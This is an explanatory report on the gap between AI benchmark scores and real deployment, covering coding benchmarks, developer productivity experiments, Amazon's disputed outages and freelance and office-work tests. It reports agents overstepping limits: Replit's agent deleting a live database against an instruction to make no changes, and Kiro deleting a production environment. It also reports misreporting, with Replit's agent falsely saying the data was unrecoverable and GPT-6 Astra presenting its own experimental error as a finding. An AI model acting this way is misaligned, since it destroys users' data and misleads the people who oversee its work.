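FrontierCode is the closest follow-up on newer models. Maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and set the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any condition scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues chose difficult tasks and did not publish a tests-only score for the same patches, so these results cannot show whether METR's gap has narrowed. The scores are also out of date, because Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

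Researchers have also examined the pull requests that agents submit to public projects, where a merge is a real decision. Whether a pull request is merged is a poor measure of its quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected* (2026) inspected 717 of them by hand and found that the outcome depends on the project's way of working as well as the agent's ability. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and another in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Maintainers may therefore have rejected many sound patches and merged many others without reading them carefully.

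Some merged patches do not work as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged pull requests in which agents said they had made a program faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in a way the description did not mention. Most of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

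This last result slightly weakens METR's standard for good code, which is whether a maintainer would accept it. A maintainer reading a patch may not notice that it fails to speed anything up. Performance fixes are unusually hard to review, though, because checking them requires careful timings.

### Whether AI saves programmers time

If many patches need more work after they pass the tests, that work could cancel out the time AI saves. METR has run two experiments on this.

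In the first study, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The data come from February to June 2025, so the result describes the AI tools of that period. The slowdown surprised METR because the leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now thinks the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes it slightly less surprising.

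METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

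Both newer estimates are consistent with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Many developers would no longer take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept some people away too. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

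The size of the bias is hard to guess. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speedup over the whole sample and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half gained the most, which raised the estimate to about 20%. That estimate is deliberately generous, but it can't account for tasks unlike any in the data.

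Developers report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But in March 2025, the developers in METR's experiment were, on average, slower with AI. This is some reason to discount the second estimate as well as the first, although the survey asked about value rather than speed and covered different people. METR's own staff, who know the experiment's result best, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

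The refusals are still informative, because many of these developers turned down paid work rather than do it without AI. They could be wrong about how much time they save, as developers were in early 2025, but if the tools disappointed most of their users, a forecaster would expect them to choose the opposite.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon sells AI coding tools and has pushed its own engineers to use them. Between December 2025 and March 2026 it had several outages that reporters linked to those tools, though Amazon disputes most of the reporting.

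The first was in mid-December. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, had let a coding tool called Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro can act without step-by-step instructions, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which also includes Amazon's reply. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS normally requires it.

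Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. It says that the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer asked about it. It also says that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same with that much access. The access did make the deletion possible, but an engineer with the same access would also have had to think that deleting the environment was a sensible repair. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

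The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident, involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. This suggests that something did happen and that the dispute is about how to describe it.

The March 2026 outages were far more serious. Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note for a meeting about the incidents described a "trend of incidents" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that somebody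 deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the newspaper saw both versions. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times report's best-known claim, that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denies this. It says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and it made no new approval rule for engineers who use AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the Financial Times has corrected parts of its first report.

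Amazon did tighten its rules, though. For 90 days, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before altering any of about 335 critical retail systems, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. The rule applied whether or not AI had helped write the changes, so Amazon could add a good deal of human checking and still truthfully deny having a rule about AI. The deleted line in the briefing note is harder to interpret. Managers may have removed an embarrassing finding, or an early guess that the investigation had not confirmed.

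Amazon and the newspaper's sources both have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells the tools, and the sources were anonymous employees at a company that had just cut about 30,000 corporate jobs. Amazon's admissions are the safest evidence. It concedes that an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool in March, and that AI tools were involved in the December interruption, which it attributes to an engineer having broader permissions than expected. Amazon has not said which models the tools used or how often the tools make such mistakes.

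### Deleted databases at Replit and elsewhere

The best-known accident of this kind happened in July 2025 at Replit, a company whose AI agent builds and runs software for people who may not know how to program. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. But it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Its messages then wrongly stated that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it himself.

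Replit kept the agent, but its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one. He also promised an easier way to restore a project from a backup, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it touch their code. Separating the databases matters most because an agent that cannot reach the live data during development cannot destroy it, even if it ignores an instruction.

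A similar accident in 2026 shows that newer tools change this little if a user gives them full access. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the tool could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the site along with years of course data. AWS support helped him restore the data. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent make and carry out the changes without safety checks, and said that AI assistants were still "saving a lot of time".

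None of these people or companies gave up coding agents. AWS and Amazon's retail arm added human sign-off, and Replit limited what its agent could access. Meanwhile, the share of code that AI writes kept growing. In early 2026, METR cited an estimate that Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of the code changes saved to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Anthropic told Nolan that AI generated between 70% and 90% of the company's code.

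### Why review lets firms use a less reliable agent

Rabanser and colleagues explained the spread of imperfect coding assistants by the fact that programmers review their suggestions, and simple arithmetic shows how much unreliability that review can absorb. Let W be the time a programmer needs to write a change by hand, R the time needed to instruct the agent and review its patch, and p the chance that the patch is acceptable. If the programmer reviews every patch and rewrites the bad ones by hand, then

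time saved = pW − R

If a change takes a programmer an hour by hand and 15 minutes to instruct an agent and review its work, the agent breaks even on time at a 25% success rate. An unattended service bot with that success rate would be useless.

Automatic tests further lower the success rate an agent needs to be worth using, because they reject many bad patches before anybody reads them. On METR's adjusted figures, 32% of all patches were fit to merge, compared with about 57% of those that passed the tests. At 32%, instructing the agent and reviewing its work must take less than 19 minutes of the hour for the agent to be worth using. At 57%, they can take up to 34 minutes. So an agent can be worth using even if a benchmark overstates how much work it finishes.

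This assumes that the reviewer catches every bad patch. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, and each one that gets through later costs L in repairs, then

time saved = W − R − (1 − p)(sW + (1 − s)L)

With p at 57% and perfect review, the programmer saves about 19 minutes per change. If p stays the same but one bad patch in ten gets through review, and each of those takes ten hours to repair, the programmer loses about four minutes per change.

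Review does seem to become less thorough. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people "stop reviewing the code altogether", and the public pull requests with no recorded human review suggest the same. A firm that sees more failures can improve the agent or the review, but it controls only the review. It makes sense to spend extra review time where L is highest, as Amazon did when it chose its ordering and payment systems for the reset.

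However, review can prevent damage only if it happens before a change takes effect. Programmers can usually undo a bad change to the code, since their tools keep every earlier version, but a deleted database is gone unless somebody has a backup. The agents at Replit and Grigorev's site acted directly on live systems, as did the one at AWS, according to the Financial Times, so there was no patch for anyone to read. When an agent can act directly on live systems, a firm has to restrict what it may do or require approval first.

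### Surveys that blame AI for outages

The most alarming figures on AI code come from companies that sell products to fix it. The main finding in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) is that 81% of engineering leaders surveyed had seen an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey covered 300 senior people at large US and British companies in July and August 2026. Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for it, and the research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

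Even if accurate, the 81% figure is little evidence of how often AI code fails, because it counts companies rather than changes. If a company makes 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a one-in-600 chance of causing an incident, the company has an 81% chance of at least one incident. Large companies also had outages before they used AI, and the survey has no comparable figure from that time. Managers had to judge for themselves whether AI was to blame, and people who were there can disagree about that, as the argument at Amazon shows.

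Undo also surveyed only people working on critical software with complex code, which is a difficult setting. Its finding that 79% of them release software no faster than before AI is more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to assign blame. This is consistent with the time saved writing code going into checking it. The respondents' engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, but without comparable figures from before AI, it is unclear how much of the debugging is new.

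Other vendors' studies have similar problems. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written ones as in human-written ones. The security firm Apiiro found that developers who used AI introduced roughly ten times more security problems, but part of that increase would come from volume if those developers also wrote much more code. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI's output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. Senior developers may get less from AI, or they may notice more of its mistakes.

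All of these firms gain if managers worry about AI code, so their numbers should be treated with caution, but may still be right. Undo itself recommends that companies judge AI by their defect rates and how long they take to resolve problems. Most large software companies already keep such records, and comparing the same teams before and after they adopted AI would be far better evidence than a manager's memory of an outage.

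## What benchmarks leave out, and tests built closer to real work

The gap that METR's maintainers found between passing tests and being fit to merge is one case of a wider problem. Test writers need tasks that many models can attempt under equal conditions and that somebody can grade at a reasonable price. To meet these requirements, they leave out things that a firm using AI has to deal with, which usually makes the work easier. But tests also contain mistakes that lower scores, so a forecaster can't correct a benchmark just by adjusting its scores downward.

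### What test writers take out

Test writers favour tasks whose results a program or an expert can check. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, most benchmarks cover narrow jobs such as fixing bugs, solving maths problems and writing reports. Choosing such tasks raises scores because models are best at work that can be checked. A developer can train a model on thousands of maths problems by rewarding right answers, but can't do the same for deciding which of a client's wishes matters most, because there is no answer key.

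Even tests built from real jobs include only some kinds of jobs. The Remote Labor Index includes only freelance projects whose results an evaluator can judge by looking or listening. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tested AI agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to the client's satisfaction, which leaves out every job where the client rejected the result. Other filters probably lower scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers only fields where the strongest models are worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading. This suits people who forecast frontier models, but a GDPx score has little bearing on whether a voice bot can answer a bank's calls.

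Test instructions are complete, unlike many customers' requests, so a test also can't show what an agent does when a detail is missing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents. A 2024 study it cites found that when a request lacks a necessary detail, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking. If a customer with two bookings asks an agent to cancel "my booking", an agent that guesses will cancel the wrong one half the time, which it could avoid by asking. A test with complete instructions gives the same score to an agent that guesses and one that asks, and that score is too high for the one that guesses. Newer models may ask more often than those in the 2024 study.

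In a test environment, files, prices and software stay as the author left them. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that authors also remove private data and a company's policies, which probably simplifies the task. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, adds some mess back by filling the agent's folders with duplicates and half-finished projects. Few tests include anything like the outdated wiki page that led to wrong advice for an Amazon engineer. An unchanging test can also get easier over time. About 5% of the public tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, are set at a date that has now passed. One is to write an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

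A benchmark that counts every failure equally can give the higher score to the agent whose failures cost more. Suppose one agent fails ten tasks in a hundred, and each failure costs $5 to put right. Another fails five, four of which cost $5 each and one $1,000. The second agent scores 95% against the first's 90%, but its failures cost $1,020 against $50. Rabanser and colleagues weight rule breaches by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. Their scale still counts a severe breach as only four times worse than a mild one, and the gap between a wrong burger and a wrong answer about a debt is probably much larger.

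Nearly all tests are also one-shot. The agent gets a written brief, works alone and hands in its output, whereas a colleague would ask questions, show drafts and take corrections. This makes some scores too low, because a round of feedback would fix many errors, and others too high, because long-running work requires the agent to keep track of a growing history. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks. When researchers put the same tasks inside a longer history of interaction, success fell below 10%, mostly because the agents lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops.

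ORGWorld, a new benchmark, tries to test this by putting 18 models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and company rules apply. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. The top two ranked in the opposite order on the 16-answer measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, so completing a workday seems to depend partly on abilities other than answering short questions consistently.

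Developers also train towards popular tests. Public tasks and their solutions sometimes end up in the training data, and developers sometimes train their models on similar tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college entrance test. Such teaching raises the score more than it raises performance on other work. Keeping tasks secret helps prevent this. The Remote Labor Index has published only 10 of its 240 projects and GDPval 220 of its 1,320 tasks, whereas all 480 tasks in APEX-Agents are public.

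### Broken tests and weak set-ups

Faulty tasks are common even in widely used benchmarks. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months that began before the recommendation. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in the same way, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final call, and judged 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and that review found 249 broken. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

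The audit found four kinds of fault, which bias the score in different directions.

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the prompt never mentioned | Too low |
| The prompt leaves out requirements that hidden tests enforce | Too low |
| The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass | Too high |

Most of the faults should therefore make models look worse than they are. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Tests that check too little can explain only some of those passes, because the engineers named that as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. To pass the rest, the model must have satisfied seemingly unfair tests. It may have inferred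 the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the original fixes in training. The score doesn't show which, so 80.3% could underestimate or overestimate the model's skill.

Wrong answer keys can lower the score of an agent that acts correctly. If the keys for all 24 faulty airline tasks in tau-bench rejected the right action, a perfect agent would score 52% on the full set of 50. An agent that made the same mistakes as the keys would score higher, even though an airline would prefer the perfect agent.

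The set-up around a model can also hold it back. In TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning under many constraints, reasoning models completed about 10% of the plans, and about 65% when researchers connected them to software that checks each plan against the constraints, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. A firm willing to build such a checker should expect a rate closer to the second figure. But a better set-up doesn't always help this much. The first agents on the Remote Labor Index had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham report that after the index's developers lengthened the time limit and installed more programs, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only 4% of the projects.

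Refusals lower scores too. Anthropic's safeguards make Claude Fable 5 decline some questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's standing fell significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. It ranked at or near the top where testers passed those questions to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Passing the questions on is better for forecasting capabilities, but counting refusals as failures is more useful to a biology company whose requests the model declines.

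### A research group tests AI on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to avoid most of these problems by testing models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that each model had about as much context as a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's staff marked the results against the criteria they apply to each other's work.

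Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the criteria they meet may be the easy ones. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A marker who checked only for a completed experiment and a clear conclusion might have passed this work.

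Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than its predecessor, but none of the newer models met the standard for an employee on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on the data centre analysis. In research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model whether its work was good enough would not save a firm much checking.

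GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, eight points above Fable 5.1, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about five points over GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 169. If Epoch used the same tasks and standards in both rounds, the eight-point gain on the index came with a 17-point gain on real work at one company, and the gain of about five points came with none at the other. Two pairs of models can't establish a pattern, but a buyer who relied on the index would have missed a large difference.

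The study is small, with one attempt at each of eleven tasks, and Epoch's staff had a reason for bias, since they were judging models that might replace them. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore leaves out a task that a model could usually do. Whenever test writers replace tasks that models have mastered, progress looks smaller than it is.

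### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) aims to connect AI progress to paid work by testing agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

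The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the gain came from a better set-up, which now gives agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. If Fable 5 had used its full budget of $150 on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, more than the $600 or so that clients paid on average. Actual spending was lower, since the Center set the budget so that most projects would finish within it, but a client would also have to pick out the one good result in every six.

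That search gets harder as models improve. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center, found that 35.7% of failed submissions at launch were incomplete or malformed, such as cut-off videos and empty folders. A client notices these at once, but later failures can look finished. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have seen a crude, untextured model. AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks, shows a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models miss files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader could catch only by combining several sources. The best model, Fable 5, fully solved 3% of the tasks.

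An AI judge doesn't solve the problem yet. The Center built one, tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, and then applied it to two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.3%. The Center attributes the gap to agents' difficulty with professional software, which they must operate to judge a 3D model or a video and which is among their weakest skills. Those skills are improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model on a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is good enough for following a trend, but it isn't accurate enough for deciding whether to dismiss the freelancers.

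The index has no usable time horizon, which is the most awkward result for a forecaster. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything they did slightly better. They fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but take minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. METR's method assumes that success falls as human time rises. That assumption fits software, but on this evidence a forecaster can't apply a horizon measured in software to freelance work in general.

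OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output, with 30 tasks per occupation. Experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average, and other experts compare the AI's result with a human's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%. That month, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, but GDPval's tasks mostly involve documents and spreadsheets, while the index's mostly involve multimedia.

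GDPval's 74% also doesn't measure how bad the other 26% were. A loss is recorded whether the expert slightly prefers the human report or finds a dangerous error in the AI's. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with perfect scores on these tests would change how people do their jobs, with more delegating and checking, rather than replace them.

### Whether the scores rise as fast

The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, allow a rough comparison of tests that started from very different levels. A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% multiplies the odds by about seven, though it is much smaller in percentage points than a rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The APEX-Agents figure for June comes from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), in which Gemini 3.5 Flash leads APEX-Agents.

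| Test | Change in best score | Period | Odds multiplied by | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months | 13 | 2.1 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 15.8% | 8 months | 7 | 2.8 months |
| APEX-Agents | 30% to 49.6% | 4 months | 2.3 | 3.3 months |

On this measure, the two tests closer to paid work improved at roughly two thirds to three quarters of the speed of the coding benchmark. The comparison is fragile because the index's starting score rests on only six successes and could easily have been half as high or nearly twice as high. Part of the index's gain also came from better tools and a larger budget, and some of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro may come from broken tests and leaked solutions. Still, the figures suggest that progress isn't confined to artificial tests.

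The larger difference is in the level of the scores. If the best agent's odds of matching freelancers on the Remote Labor Index kept doubling about every three months, it would match them on half of the projects in early 2027 and on nine tenths around the end of that year. A forecaster who accepts this extrapolation should therefore treat a low score on realistic work mainly as a sign of delay, as with the lag in reliability. The extrapolation is weakest near the end, because the remaining projects may be hard for a different reason than those already solved.

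### Whether the tests would have predicted the rollbacks

Most of the rollbacks came before these tests existed, but having them would not necessarily have led a firm to expect trouble. GDPval would probably have encouraged Klarna. One of its public tasks is to answer an inquiry about a US government retirement plan in a single email. The customer never replies and the agent cannot escalate the case, so a good score does not show which contacts will still need people or how long those contacts will take.

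A law firm would have learned a little more from these tests, because APEX-Agents includes corporate law. But a marking scheme that lists the facts an answer should contain doesn't automatically penalise an invented case added to them. Upwork's scheme could, because its experts list pitfalls as well as requirements, and a job has to meet every critical criterion to count as complete. Tests in which the data has no owner would not have caught the Replit database deletion. All of these tests cover digital work, so they leave out physical work such as that in a Starbucks storeroom.

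Epoch's method would have done better than the public tests because it uses the firm's own tasks, context and standards. Having both the app and a person count ten storerooms would probably have exposed the errors that Starbucks employees described. The method works less well for rare errors. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 57% chance of completing 11 tasks without a failure. In the invented customer service example, where an error cost $200, automation lost money if its extra error rate was above 1.85%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error at that rate, the firm would have to check about 160 conversations, and it would need many more to estimate the rate.

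Many firms manage the uncertainty by limiting the agent instead of measuring it. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases through in-depth interviews. In their survey, 68% of agents in production ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their output. The hardest part of development was making agents reliable. The ten-step limit makes sense because failures compound. Even an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish only about 60% of ten-step jobs.

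The survey covers people whose agents had reached production, so it can't show how many firms tried letting agents run longer without human checks and gave up. It also dates from late 2025, and firms may have loosened the limits for newer models. But a firm that has a person check its agent's work every ten steps has never removed human oversight, and that person can correct the agent's mistakes without the firm having to announce a reversal.

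## Reversals whose main cause was not the AI's ability

A firm can bring people back for reasons that would apply even if the AI never made a mistake, though news reports tend to treat any reversal as a judgment on the technology. A fairly good test is whether the reversal would still have happened if the system had made no more errors than the staff it replaced. If so, the case provides little evidence about what AI can do. If not, errors were a necessary part of the cause, but other things may have contributed.

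The AI's errors are compared with the staff's because people also take down orders wrongly and misread policies. The two have to be compared on the same cases, since a bot that answers only easy questions has not matched the people who answered all of them, and their errors have to be about equally serious. The comparison also applies to the whole system the firm built, including its data and instructions. Even when errors did cause a reversal, the fault may lie in what the firm gave the model.

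### Customers and employees who want a person

According to IBM's *AskHR*, the company began building chatbots for human resources (HR) questions in 2016 and later combined 25 of them into one assistant, AskHR. Soon after the launch, IBM told 21,000 first-line managers that they would no longer have dedicated HR partners and closed the global HR email address and telephone number. Over the next year, user satisfaction fell to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100.

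The score later rose to +74. IBM credits faster automated help, the addition of generative AI, and a quicker route to a live expert, so it extended the automation while also improving access to people. Even a bot that never made a mistake might have annoyed managers who had lost a colleague they could call. But the early chatbots could handle only a limited range of questions, so lack of ability probably explains part of the drop too.

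The same doubt applies to claims about what customers want. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that angry customers want a human on the line. Jason Leverant, who runs the staffing company AtWork, told The Washington Times (2026) that managers like AI customer service but consumers "hate it". Both work in businesses that benefit when firms hire people. The most common complaint in the Verint survey was unanswered questions, which is a complaint about the AI's ability.

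Customers' dislike of bots should fade as bots improve if it comes from bad experiences with them, but not if customers simply want to deal with a person. Klarna's promise that customers can always reach a human fits either explanation. A firm could test which is right by letting customers choose between the bot and a person, then checking whether those who got a correct answer from the bot choose it again.

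### A wrong forecast and a union that challenged it

Commonwealth Bank of Australia would probably have had to restore the 45 customer service jobs it cut even if its voice bot had made no mistakes, because its forecast of call volumes was wrong. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* attributes the reversal to weeks of pressure from members and the dispute at the workplace tribunal.

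That pressure helps to explain why the bank backed down so quickly and publicly. But the union would have had a much weaker case if calls to staff had fallen as the bank predicted. The bank seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since People Matters reports that it is reviewing how it assesses operational data when new technology affects its staffing plans.

### Running costs

An accurate system can still cost too much to run. In the customer service formula, a system that makes no extra errors saves money only if

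A < (1 − r) × H

where A and H are, as before, the costs per contact of the AI and of a person, and r is the share escalated. In the $6 example with 30% escalation, the limit is $4.20 per contact, and most chatbots would pass easily. With a drive-through order that takes 50 cents of an employee's time and 20% escalation, the limit is 40 cents. Running costs therefore matter most where the human work is cheap, or where an agent works for hours on a single job.

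*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, has said AI still costs far more than human labour. That can't be true everywhere, since IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* says that AskHR contributed to a 40% cut in the HR team's operating costs over four years. High running costs could plausibly cause a rollback, but none of the firms in the best-known rollbacks has publicly blamed them, so there is no clear case of this. If a firm did reverse its automation for this reason, cheaper computing could undo the reversal without any improvement in the model's abilities.

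### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford is probably the most widely reported case of 2026, and a mixed one. In June its executives told reporters that the company had relied too heavily on AI. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said they had mistakenly thought that giving AI the company's design requirements "would produce a high-quality product". Over three years Ford had brought in 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards".

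Only some of these people were rehired, although headlines described them that way. Rogelberg reports that the group included former Ford employees and people from suppliers. In a statement quoted in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz), the company says it added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300 veterans, so the other 50 or so may have been promoted. Ford has not said how many of the hires had worked there before.

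Ford used at least two kinds of automation. On the assembly line, it uses MAIVS, an image-recognition system that runs on IBM software. iPhones photograph parts such as electrical connectors, and a model trained on pictures of good and bad parts passes or fails each one (WardsAuto, 2026). Ford's partnership with IBM dates from 2020, before the current generation of language models. The system has made 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems, about one in 375. Ford has not published how many of those flags were false or how many defects the system missed, so these figures do not give an error rate.

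Poon's admission seems to be mainly about the AI that Ford used at the design stage, before any part reaches a plant. Ford has not identified that software. The software may have included a language model to read design requirements, which are largely text, but the company's account doesn't confirm this. The hiring began around 2023. If disappointment with AI prompted it from the start, the first tools that disappointed Ford were at least three years old when the story broke.

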